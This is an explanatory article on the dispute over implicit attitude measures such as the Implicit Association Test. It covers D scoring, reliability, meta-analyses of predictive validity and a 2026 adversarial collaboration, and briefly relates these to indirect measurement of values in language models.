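# What the Dispute over Implicit Attitude Tests Teaches about Measuring the Values of AI Systems

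## What is an implicit measure, and why was it invented?

An implicit measure estimates a person's attitude without asking the person about it. The person does a quick task, such as sorting words and pictures, and a researcher infers the attitude from the speed or direction of the responses. The best-known example is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists at the University of Washington published in 1998. By 2021, it had appeared in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021, *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*). Psychologists still disagree about how stable the scores are, what they reflect and whether they predict how people act. Researchers now use similar methods on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and may face the same problems.

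"Indirect measure" is the plainer name, since researchers dispute whether "implicit" should describe the procedure or something in the mind.

### Why questionnaires came under suspicion

By the 1980s White Americans expressed much less hostility toward Black Americans than they once had, yet wide racial gaps remained in housing, employment, education, health care and policing. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) describes this mismatch as the puzzle that started the field. Answers to slightly less direct questions were also less encouraging. For example, support for a federal role in securing racial equality in employment fell from 38 per cent in 1964 to 28 per cent in 1996.

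Earlier exclusion still affects wealth and schooling, so gaps in outcomes do not prove that anyone is discriminating today, and experiments are better evidence. *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions* compared how two groups of White participants, one in 1988–89 and the other in 1998–99, assessed Black and White job candidates. The later group reported less prejudice. Both groups treated the candidates alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated against Black candidates when the qualifications were less clear. Discrimination has also persisted in hiring outside the laboratory. Quillian, Pager and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, pooled 28 experiments in which researchers sent applications to employers. Since 1989, White applicants had received on average 36 per cent more callbacks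 than African Americans.

A self-report, which is an answer to a direct question about one's own attitudes, may miss attitudes that people know they have but keep quiet about. In 1971 Jones and Sigall tried to solve this problem with a "bogus pipeline". They convinced participants that a machine was reading their true attitudes from bodily signals, so that lying seemed pointless. Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) recount in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes* that the trick changed people's answers. But it requires an elaborate deception and still relies on self-report.

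It also does not help when people do not know their own attitudes. Morehouse and Banaji give this possibility the most weight. People like to think well of themselves and have limited access to what drives their judgements, so someone could answer a questionnaire sincerely and still be wrong about their own attitudes.

Since the 1970s, memory researchers had used reaction times to estimate how closely two ideas are linked in a person's mind. In the 1980s, John Dovidio, Nancy Evans and Richard Tyler showed people the word "Black" or "White", then a trait such as "ambitious" or "lazy", and asked whether the trait could ever be true of the group. People answered faster when good traits followed "White" and when bad traits followed "Black".

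### The IAT, block by block

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the IAT with a thought experiment. A person must first say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, which is easy. The rule for faces then stays the same but the rule for names is swapped, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Most people would slow down or make mistakes, because the new rule conflicts with links they already have. The size of the slowdown indicates how strong those links are.

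The race version replaces male and female with Black and White, and names with good and bad words. On each trial a face or a word appears, and the person presses a left or a right key to sort it as fast as possible. These are the standard trial counts:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black | White |
| 2 | 20 | good | bad |
| 3 | 20 | Black or good | White or bad |
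| 4 | 40 | Black or good | White or bad |
| 5 | 30 | White | Black |
| 6 | 20 | White or good | Black or bad |
| 7 | 40 | White or good | Black or bad |

In blocks 1 and 2, the person practices sorting faces, then words such as "joy" and "awful". In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate and share the same two keys, so the left key is right for both a Black face and a good word. Block 5 returns to faces alone, with the sides reversed and ten extra trials to weaken the old habit. Blocks 6 and 7 mix faces and words again under the new pairing. If the person presses the wrong key, the timer keeps running until they press the right one. Usually half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look a little stronger.

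The labels "Black" and "White" stay on the screen throughout, so participants can see what the test is about. The test is indirect because the score comes from how fast they respond, not from opinions they report.

### From reaction times to a D score

The obvious score is the difference between a person's average times for the two pairings, but this difference is bigger for people who respond slowly, whatever their attitudes. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) showed this distortion in results from an IAT about George W. Bush and Al Gore that visitors to a public website had taken. Among strong supporters of either man, the slowest twentieth appeared to favour their candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest twentieth.

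Their remedy was the D score, which divides the difference by the spread of the person's own times:

D = (mean time for Black + good − mean time for White + good) ÷ standard deviation of all times under both pairings

The standard deviation measures how far a person's times typically lie from their average. Someone might average 700 milliseconds when White shares a key with good and 850 when Black does, with a standard deviation of 300. The difference is 150, so D is 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5. A person who is twice as slow at everything, with averages of 1,400 and 1,700 and a standard deviation of 600, has twice the raw difference but the same D. On the Bush–Gore data, using D reduced the gap between slow and fast supporters from sixfold to about 1.4-fold.

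Researchers first discard any trial longer than ten seconds and exclude anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, because such fast answers suggest random key-pressing. They then do the calculation separately for the shorter blocks (3 and 6) and the longer ones (4 and 7), and average the two results.

D resembles Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. Cohen's d divides the gap between the two pairings by the spread of times within each pairing, whereas D divides it by the spread of all the times together. A larger gap also increases this overall spread, so D always stays between −2 and 2.

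By convention, a positive score on the race test means a preference for White and zero means no preference. In 2015 Blanton and colleagues argued that the neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so the usual scoring would label too many people as favouring White. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero with a pooled analysis of 36 studies, each of which gave people three related IATs. The correlations among the three tests fitted a neutral point almost exactly at zero. That defence depends on a theory of how people's associations are related, so someone who doubts the theory can still question whether zero is neutral.

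In 1998, Greenwald and colleagues gave a race IAT to 26 White students, who took on average 179 milliseconds longer per trial when Black names shared a key with pleasant words than when White names did. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had reported either no preference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of those 19 showed a preference for White people on the IAT. Morehouse and Banaji found a similar pattern among 3.3 million Americans who took the test online between 2007 and 2020. In that sample, 65 per cent linked White with good by more than a small margin (a D above 0.15), while only 29 per cent said they preferred White people. The participants were volunteers, so these percentages describe visitors to the website, not the country.

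### Two alternatives

In evaluative priming, the person briefly sees something and then judges an unrelated word. Fazio and colleagues first timed students as they sorted 24 adjectives into good and bad. The students later repeated the task, but with a photograph of a face shown for 315 milliseconds before each adjective. They believed the study was about word meaning and that they had to remember the faces. If a Black face speeds up a student's response to "disgusting" more than a White face does, and speeds up the response to "wonderful" less, the researcher infers a more negative attitude toward Black people.

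In an earlier experiment, Patricia Devine had flashed words such as "lazy" and "welfare" at people too briefly for them to notice, and found the same effect in those with high and low prejudice scores. But such words might call up a stereotype that everybody knows, whether or not they believe it, so Fazio and colleagues used faces instead. If faces also did only that, people's responses should have differed little. They did differ, and the differences among White students partly predicted their other race-related judgements and behaviour.

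*An inkblot for attitudes* (2005) introduced the affect misattribution procedure, which doesn't rely on reaction times. A picture or word appears briefly, followed by an unfamiliar symbol such as a Chinese character, and the person says whether the symbol looks pleasant. The usual explanation, given in *Watch the target!*, is that people mistake their reaction to the picture or word for a reaction to the symbol. The procedure tends to work even when people are trying not to be influenced. Instructions typically warn participants about the possible bias and tell them to resist it, as in *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, where each word stayed on screen for 75 milliseconds.

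### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the dispute over these measures is about correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An r of 0.5 explains 25 per cent of the variance, and an r of 0.2 explains 4 per cent. Among the 26 students in the 1998 study, the average correlation between IAT scores and questionnaire answers was 0.14, which explains about 2 per cent of the variance.

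Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or splits it into parts. Bathroom scales that show 70 kilograms and then 76 a minute later are unreliable, whatever the person really weighs. For an IAT, researchers can compare scores from two halves of the trials (internal consistency) or give the whole test again on another day (test–retest reliability). Greenwald and colleagues report averages of 0.80 for internal consistency, from 257 studies, and 0.50 for test–retest reliability, from 58. A test–retest correlation of 0.50 means that half the variance in scores on a given day is stable. The correlation isn't squared to get this share, because it compares two equally noisy measurements of the same thing.

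A reliable measure can still be useless for a given purpose. Predictive validity is how well scores predict the behaviour of interest, which psychologists call the criterion. For a race IAT given to recruiters, the criterion might be how often each recruiter calls Black applicants back. Reviews that pool results from many studies disagree about how well the IAT predicts such behaviour.

Incremental validity is how much a measure adds to what other measures already explain. Suppose a five-minute questionnaire explains 9 per cent of the variance in recruiters' callbacks, and the questionnaire and the IAT together explain 10 per cent. The IAT adds only one percentage point, though it might explain more on its own. Incremental validity is arguably the fairest test of indirect measures, since the whole case for them was that questionnaires miss something.

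A score has construct validity if it reflects the attribute researchers intend it to measure, which they call the construct. The 1998 paper raised a rival explanation for its race result. White students may have been less familiar with the Black names, and people tend to like familiar things more. One part of construct validity is discriminant validity, which is evidence that a score does not track some other attribute, such as general slowness. In the Bush–Gore data, the raw time difference correlated at 0.34 with how slow people were overall, while D correlated at only 0.07.

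Construct validity is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe the attitude itself and compare, as the choice of D shows. Greenwald and colleagues chose it from several candidates in 2003 partly because it agreed best with people's self-reports, which is an odd criterion for a test meant to avoid the limits of self-report. They defended the choice by analogy with height and weight. A better ruler will raise the correlation between the two, even though they are different things, because height affects weight. In the same way, a better measure of associations should agree more closely with self-reports if associations affect both. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that associations are what the two measures have in common, which is much of what the critics question.

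### What a language model is, and why researchers test it indirectly

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

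A model's token probabilities give more information than its printed answer. If a model chooses option A over option B, the odds might have been 95 to 5 or 55 to 45, and a researcher with access to the probabilities can tell which. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, because the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

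A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it makes a prediction, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some attribute from them. Psychologists have no comparably complete record of a person's internal activity.

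Training determines how a language model behaves. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people and full of their associations and opinions. They then train it further on examples of good answers, and reward answers that human raters or other models rate highly. This later training changes how the model answers questions, including questions about itself.

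A model's statement that it treats all groups alike may be a product of that training, and may not match how the model ranks job applicants. Researchers therefore look for its values in word associations, answer probabilities and internal activity. They hope to find a latent value, which is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes over others across situations, though a given model may not have one.

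## Do implicit measures predict what people do?

Implicit measures weakly predict how people treat members of other social groups. Across hundreds of studies, the average correlation between IAT scores and such behaviour is between about 0.10 and 0.24, depending on which results a reviewer counts. Psychologists disagree about whether effects this small matter and whether the IAT detects anything that a questionnaire would miss. It is also unclear whether the associations behind the scores cause the behaviour.

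### The first large review

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 122 research reports with 14,900 participants, on subjects including politics, shopping and close relationships as well as race. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses, which explains 7.5 per cent of the variance. The average correlation for self-reports was higher, at 0.361 (13 per cent), but the correlations varied much more from one sample to the next.

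In 32 samples of behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted behaviour better than self-report did, with an average correlation of 0.236 compared with 0.118. Supporters of the test had hoped for this result, because people have strong reasons not to answer questions about race frankly. Across the whole review, using both measures predicted behaviour better than using either alone.

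The IAT and self-reports both predicted behaviour best in studies where they agreed with each other. This fits less well with the original case for the IAT, because its inventors wanted it for situations where people's answers are a poor guide to their attitudes.

### A second look at two experiments

The reliability of an average depends on the quality of the studies behind it. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (2009), the psychologist Hart Blanton and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from two experiments that were prominent in the case for the IAT. In the first, from 2001, White students talked with a White experimenter and a Black one. Students with higher race IAT scores appeared to treat the White experimenter relatively better. In the second, from 2005, participants played a manager rating job applicants. IAT scores predicted discrimination when a memo from the company's president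 had given a business reason for hiring a White person.

Blanton and colleagues found that adding IAT scores barely reduced the errors in predicting behaviour, and that the scores didn't allow anyone to predict what a particular person would do. The results they reanalysed also did not hold up once they allowed for disagreement among the people rating the behaviour, used other reasonable statistical models, or accounted for a few extreme participants.

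In the 2001 experiment, the students as a group treated the Black experimenter better than the White one, so a student could have a high IAT score and still treat the two alike. The original correlation could not show this because it only compared students with one another. It could show that high scorers favoured the White experimenter more than low scorers did, but not that anyone discriminated against the Black one.

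The reanalysis covered only two experiments, so it could not overturn a review of 122 reports. But it weakened two of the results that people had used to make strong claims about the test.

### Which correlations should count?

Blanton and several of the same critics then ran their own meta-analysis, *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013). It pooled studies of race and ethnicity with 5,433 participants and sorted the outcomes into six kinds: interpersonal behaviour, judgements of people, policy preferences, small behaviours such as body language, response times and brain activity. The average correlation between IAT scores and these outcomes was 0.148, which explains 2.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 5.6 per cent for the earlier figure of 0.236. The IAT predicted the outcomes no better than simple questionnaires did.

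Most of the gap between 0.236 and 0.148 came from different rules for including results. Greenwald and colleagues had counted only correlations that theory gave some reason to expect, while Oswald and colleagues also counted many that theory gave no reason to expect.

Suppose a study records how much each participant donates to a Black student group and to a White one. The race IAT compares attitudes toward Black and White people, so it should predict the difference between the two donations. There is less reason to expect it to predict the donation to the White group alone, which also depends on how generous the person is. A reviewer who includes that correlation will probably find a lower average correlation between the IAT and behavior.

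Later data support this explanation. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) found an average correlation of 0.13 to 0.15 when researchers scored behaviour as a comparison between two groups, and 0.05 when they scored only behaviour toward the group that does not face stigma.

Either rule can bias the estimate. The strict rule leaves out irrelevant results, but a researcher who has already seen a disappointing correlation can exclude it by deciding that nobody should have expected a positive one. The inclusive rule leaves less room for this and better reflects how the IAT performs in the studies psychologists actually run. However, it probably understates how well the test can predict behaviour when a study matches the two closely.

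### Can a small correlation matter?

In 2015 Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that even the lower estimate was large enough to matter to society. A small bias can do a lot of harm if it affects many people at once or the same person again and again.

In a hypothetical career with five rounds of promotion, White candidates have a 50 per cent chance of passing each round and Black candidates have a 48 per cent chance. The difference would be hard to notice in any single round, but about 3.1 per cent of White candidates would pass all five, compared with 2.5 per cent of Black candidates. Black candidates would therefore be about 18 per cent less likely to reach the top.

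Kurdi and colleagues apply the argument to the 5.7 million job openings that US employers had in March 2017. They calculate that if one man and one equally qualified woman had applied for each job, a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would have given 3.36 million of the jobs to men and 2.34 million to women.

But those totals do not follow from the correlation alone, for the same reason that the 2001 experiment was misleading. It describes only how managers with higher scores differ from those with lower scores. If the higher-scoring half chose the man 55 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring half chose him 45 per cent of the time, the correlation would be 0.10, but men and women would get the same number of jobs. If the lower-scoring half instead chose men and women equally often and the higher-scoring half chose the man 60 per cent of the time, the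 correlation would still be about 0.10, but men would get 570,000 more jobs than women. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers have to measure discrimination directly, for example by sending employers matched applications.

The critics replied in 2015 that such thought experiments depend on untested assumptions. The correlations come mostly from controlled laboratory studies and may not hold in workplaces or on police patrols, where many other things influence a decision. Small biases also add up only if they stay in the same direction, and a person's IAT score can change a good deal from day to day.

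In *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?* (2021), Fuller mostly sides with the defenders. Fuller reads the meta-analyses as showing that implicit racial biases correlate with biased behaviour, and that the effects are big enough to matter to individuals and to groups. Fuller does not conclude that the biases cause the behaviour.

The defenders are right that a weak correlation does not make a bias harmless. But their argument applies equally to a questionnaire with the same correlation, so it gives no special reason to use the IAT. It also does not help an employer identify which managers discriminate. Kurdi and colleagues, who included Greenwald and Banaji, advise against using an IAT on prejudice to decide whom to hire or admit.

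### A review of 217 reports

Kurdi and colleagues used far more data than the earlier reviews. They screened almost 4,000 research reports. 183 eligible reports lacked the necessary figures, so they wrote to the researchers, and 134 of them sent the data. The main analyses drew on 217 reports with 36,071 participants, more than six times as many as in Oswald and colleagues' review.

The studies covered gender, age, sexuality and illness as well as race. In one typical laboratory study, researchers used a race IAT to predict how far from a Black person each participant would sit. In a less typical one, researchers gave Swedish personnel managers an IAT about body weight and compared the scores with discrimination in real hiring. Kurdi and colleagues kept some studies with little theoretical basis, including one that related racial attitudes to smoking, so that their estimate would be conservative.

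The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was 0.10, so the measures accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in behaviour. The correlations varied widely, and an estimated 90 per cent of true correlations in this field fall between −0.14 and 0.32. At the bottom of that range, people who score as more biased discriminate slightly less.

| Review | Subject | Evidence | Average correlation of IAT with behaviour | Variance explained |
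|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | All subjects | 122 reports | 0.274 | 7.5% |
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | Black–White only | 32 samples | 0.236 | 5.6% |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | Race and ethnicity | 5,433 people | 0.148 | 2.2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2019 | All social groups | 217 reports | 0.10 | 1.0% |

Kurdi and colleagues also tested whether implicit measures help predict behaviour once self-reports are taken into account, which is called incremental validity. They put both into one statistical model and found a unique contribution of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for self-reports. If two people gave the same self-report but one scored a standard deviation higher on the implicit measure, the model would predict that the higher scorer's behaviour was 0.14 standard deviations more discriminatory. The 0.14 is higher than the simple average of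 0.10 because the model corrects for random error in the tests, and such error weakens correlations.

That correction requires the reliability of each test, but only 20 per cent of studies reported it for the implicit measure and 33 per cent for the self-report. Kurdi and colleagues filled the gaps with random draws from a plausible range of values, repeated the calculation 1,000 times and took the middle result. They call the findings tentative. The two contributions are too close for this review to show that either kind of measure is better.

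Most of the studies were also much too small. The median sample had 40 people, which gives a study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43, but only a 14 per cent chance of detecting one as small as Oswald and colleagues' average. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of these studies "should never have been undertaken". Selective publication of successful results, which often occurs with small studies, does not seem to have happened here. The average correlation was higher in unpublished work (0.15) than in published work (0.09), and further tests also found no sign that unsuccessful results were missing.

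Many psychologists had thought that implicit measures would be best at predicting behaviour that people hardly control, such as body language, and that self-reports would be best at predicting deliberate choices. The review supported only the second prediction. The expected correlation for self-reports rose from 0.01 for behaviour that was hard to control to 0.16 for behaviour that was easy to control. For implicit measures, it made no difference how easy the behaviour was to control or whether participants could tell that the study was about discrimination.

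What did matter was how researchers had designed the study. Kurdi and colleagues picked out 13 studies with five features:

- The study was mainly about the link between implicit measures and behaviour.
- It used a standard IAT or one similar task.
- The test used true opposites, such as fat and thin.
- The researchers scored behaviour as a comparison between two groups.
- The test closely matched the behaviour.

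The average correlation in these studies was 0.37. In six studies that did poorly on such features, it was 0.02.

A correlation of 0.37 would make the IAT a fairly good predictor by the standards of psychology, but there are reasons to doubt that figure. Kurdi and colleagues chose the features after finding that they went with higher correlations in the same data, so some of the increase may be due to chance. Researchers may also present the link with behaviour as a study's main subject because they found one. The match between test and behaviour made a clear difference only when the people rating it could see each study's results. When a rater could not see them, the difference was small enough to be chance.

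The advice to use a standard IAT is also doubtful. In the 2019 review it did better than its variants, with an average of 0.10 compared with about 0.06. But in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) found that the single-category IAT was the best predictor of the four. This test measures associations with one group instead of comparing two. Their study had more than 100,000 participants and 250 outcomes.

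### Critics and supporters run a study together

By the 2020s, another review of small studies was unlikely to persuade anyone. Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock had worked on the critical 2013 review, Eric Uhlmann on the favourable one from 2009, and Jordan Axt on the one from 2019. These four and nine others ran a new study together, which they report in Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. The study is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree settle on a design they all consider fair and publish the results jointly. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts a project on such collaborations, lists the study as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect the data.

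The participants, 2,114 White Americans, took four indirect measures of racial attitudes: a standard IAT, a single-category IAT about Black people, an evaluative priming task and the affect misattribution procedure. They also completed four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that gave them a chance to discriminate. In one task, they decided how far to trust a partner with money.

The team analysed the results with structural equation models. They estimated implicit attitudes from what the four indirect measures have in common, and did the same separately for the four self-reports and the four behavioural tasks. They then estimated how the three underlying factors relate to one another. Random error in a single test has little influence on these estimates, because the other tests do not share it. The team also ran the analysis in many different versions to check that the result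 did not depend on one debatable choice.

The self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained a further 2.5 per cent or so. Asking these participants about their attitudes was therefore a far better way to predict who would discriminate than timing their responses.

The figure of 45 per cent refers to how well questionnaires could predict the factor that the four behavioural tasks share, not what people did in any one task. The tasks had weak internal reliability, so each measured that factor poorly, and correlations with the individual tasks are much lower. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a critical blog post about the preprint, gives them for the race IAT as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. The highest explains only 2 per cent of the variance in its task. The affect misattribution procedure did about as well, at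 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12.

The self-reports may also have had an unfair advantage. Kurdi and colleagues point out that questionnaires often resemble the behavioural measures in these studies, which can raise the correlation between them, an effect psychologists call shared method variance. A person who wants to look fair can answer a questionnaire carefully and divide money just as carefully in a laboratory game, but might act differently in a rushed job interview. So the 45 per cent may overstate how well self-reports predict behaviour outside the laboratory, although nothing in the study suggests that the IAT would predict it better.

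The study found some evidence that the indirect measures predicted behaviour better for people with weaker executive function (the ability to control attention and impulses) and for people with less motivation to control prejudice. This would make sense if automatic reactions affect behaviour mainly when nothing restrains them. The result is in some tension with the 2019 finding that control made no difference, though that review compared kinds of behaviour rather than people.

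The 13 collaborators write that their results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. On the optimistic reading, indirect measures passed a hard test. They predicted something that self-reports missed, in a large-sample study that critics had helped to design. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) quotes the preprint's claim that implicit attitudes "can reliably correlate with socially important behavioral outcomes".

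The same post also emphasises the pessimistic case. The effects are about as small as those in the previous 20 years of research, and laboratory tasks are only loosely connected to the harm that prejudice does in hospitals, hiring or policing. Running four indirect tests also takes a lot of effort for an extra 2.5 per cent. These results support the pessimists if the aim is to predict what individuals will do. The optimists have a better case if the aim is to show that automatic reactions play some part in discrimination, but even that depends on how one interprets the 2.5 per cent.

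In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) argues that an implicit measure may improve predictions based on an explicit measure without reflecting a separate kind of attitude. Feraco simulated 1,000 people who each had a single attitude, which affected their behaviour, and gave each person two noisy measures of it. Neither measure had any other connection with the behaviour. Yet in a regression that included both, each seemed to contribute separately to predicting the behaviour (0.19 and 0.10), because each captured part of the attitude that the other missed. Similarly, two inaccurate thermometers together predict ice cream sales better than either alone, although both measure the same temperature.

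Feraco then added a general racial attitude to the 2026 study's model. The separate effect of the implicit factor fell to 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. However, this model has to estimate five links among its underlying factors from only three correlations. Unless it makes further assumptions, many other sets of values would fit the data equally well. The reanalysis therefore shows only that a single attitude could explain the result. Replication Index also objects that the two IATs are too alike to count as independent evidence.

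This argument changes little for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, since an extra 2.5 per cent is equally useful wherever it comes from, but it matters a great deal for the claim that people have implicit attitudes distinct from the ones they report. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organisations in which people have to answer for their decisions.

### When scores change, does behaviour follow?

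All of these results are correlations, which cannot show that implicit associations cause discrimination. A more direct test is to change people's associations and see whether their behaviour changes too. Many organisations run implicit bias training in the hope that changing associations will change behaviour.

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), by Forscher, Lai and colleagues, pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers had tried to shift people's scores on an IAT or another implicit measure. The studies covered many subjects besides race. The procedures differed widely, and few studies had compared them with one another, so Forscher and colleagues used a network meta-analysis. This method can estimate how two procedures compare by using studies that tested each against the same third condition, such as no treatment.

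Many procedures changed the scores. The most effective ones trained people to link different concepts, gave them a goal or a motive, or strained their mental resources. Procedures that made people feel threatened, affirmed their sense of self or put them in a certain mood had the least effect. The changes were usually small, less than 0.3 standard deviations, and statistical checks suggested that the published results exaggerated them. Most studies used one short session and measured only immediate effects.

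The effects on behaviour were trivial. Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, meaning whether a procedure changed behaviour by changing implicit scores, and found no evidence of it.

One explanation is that implicit associations do not cause the behaviour. They might go along with discrimination because both have a common source, such as the neighbourhood a person grew up in. Another possibility is that the procedures changed how people did the test without changing the associations, much as holding a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Fuller calls a criticism based on this meta-analysis important and does not try to answer it.

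The effect on behaviour might also be real but too small to detect. Suppose the whole average correlation of 0.10 exists because associations cause behaviour. A procedure that lowered scores by 0.3 standard deviations would then change behaviour by only 0.03 standard deviations. A single experiment would need about 35,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that change. Forscher and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence against a causal link than it first appears.

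It is much stronger evidence against using the scores to judge whether bias training works. Even if the link is causal, a typical fall in scores would barely affect how people behave. An employer who wants to know whether training has reduced discrimination needs to look at whom its managers interview, hire and promote.

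## Why do stable group averages come with unstable individual scores?

A person who takes the race IAT twice often gets quite different scores, yet the average for a large group barely changes. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, report that people's scores on an implicit measure at two different times correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.55. The average race IAT scores of US states, by contrast, correlated at 0.76 from one year to the next and at 0.69 over ten years.

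These findings are compatible. Suppose five people take the test on a Monday and again on the Friday:

| Person | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All five favour White people on both days and their average score stays the same, but the two days' scores correlate at about −0.1. Someone using Monday's scores to find the most biased person would pick E, who comes third on Friday. In larger groups, random errors raise some scores and lower others, and averaging cancels most of them out. The average of 10,000 people contains about a hundredth as much random error as one person's score.

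The large changes in individual scores are harder to explain. Brownstein and colleagues compare the problem to a lower reading on a bathroom scale. The person may have lost weight, they may be at a higher altitude, or the scale may be broken. Psychologists have proposed all three kinds of explanation for the IAT.

### Consistent within a session, unstable between sessions

The IAT's average internal consistency and test–retest reliability come from a meta-analysis of 166 articles by Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*. They calculated the same figures for other indirect measures:

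| Measure | Internal consistency | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Single-category IAT | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Evaluative priming | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The gap between the IAT's two figures suggests that about 30 per cent of the variance in its scores is real on the day of the test but doesn't last. This part might come from the person's mood, something they have just seen or how they approached the task. The half that lasts may not all reflect attitudes either, because a person may also bring the same irrelevant skills and habits to every test.

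Individual scores are more stable on questionnaires than on implicit measures. When Bertram Gawronski and colleagues tested people twice, one to two months apart, the average test–retest correlation was 0.75 for self-reports and 0.54 for implicit measures. Stability also varied by topic. On the affect misattribution procedure, the correlation was 0.64 for political attitudes but 0.38 for racial ones.

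### How noise hides a correlation

Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between implicit bias and discrimination is 0.40, and the test and the measure of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.50. Researchers would observe a correlation of 0.20, which is 0.40 multiplied by the square root of 0.50 × 0.50. The variance explained would fall from 16 per cent to 4 per cent. Even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of 0.50. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but it applies to any noisy measure, including a language model's answers if they change with the wording of the prompt.

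Which reliability to use depends on how soon the behaviour follows the IAT. If it comes weeks later, the relevant figure is the test's retest reliability of 0.50. If it comes straight afterwards, the internal consistency of 0.80 is a better guide, and using it instead would raise the observed correlation in the example from 0.20 to 0.25.

Measures of behaviour can be even noisier than the tests. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022) point out in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical “anomalies”?* that researchers often observe spontaneous behaviour only once but tend to average several observations of deliberate behaviour. They think this helps explain why implicit measures have not proved better at predicting spontaneous behaviour. If a single observation had a reliability of 0.20, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.13, close to the averages in the meta-analyses.

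That doesn't show that the true correlation is 0.40, since a weak relationship measured well would produce the same observed correlation. If both reliabilities are 0.50, the average correlation of 0.10 in the largest review implies a true correlation of 0.20, which would explain only 4 per cent of the variance. The corrected figure also applies only to a perfect test, which no employer or researcher has.

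### How much can one person's score show?

Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty in each person's score. They drew trials at random from that person's own responses, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score 2,000 times to see how much it varied. For a race IAT score of 0, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.38 to 0.38. For a score of 0.35, it ran from 0.02 to 0.68. Project Implicit, the website where most people take the test, used to tell visitors that a score of 0.35 meant a moderate bias, but the interval runs from almost no bias to a strong one.

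These intervals include only the noise within one sitting. To estimate a person's usual score, a researcher must also allow for changes from day to day, and can do so with the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across people. If we calculate the standard error from the internal consistency of 0.80, it is 0.18, and the 95 per cent interval extends 0.35 either side of the score, much as Cummins and Hussey found. If we use the retest reliability of 0.50 instead, the interval extends 0.55 either side. A score of 0.35 would then be compatible with a usual score anywhere from −0.20 to 0.90.

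Greenwald and Lai accept that the IAT is not precise enough to diagnose individuals, though they consider it reliable enough for studies of correlations. They give the example of an IAT that measured how closely people linked themselves with death or suicide. Scores predicted the odds of a suicide attempt in the next six months, but Greenwald and Lai say nobody should use a single score to predict whether a particular patient will attempt suicide.

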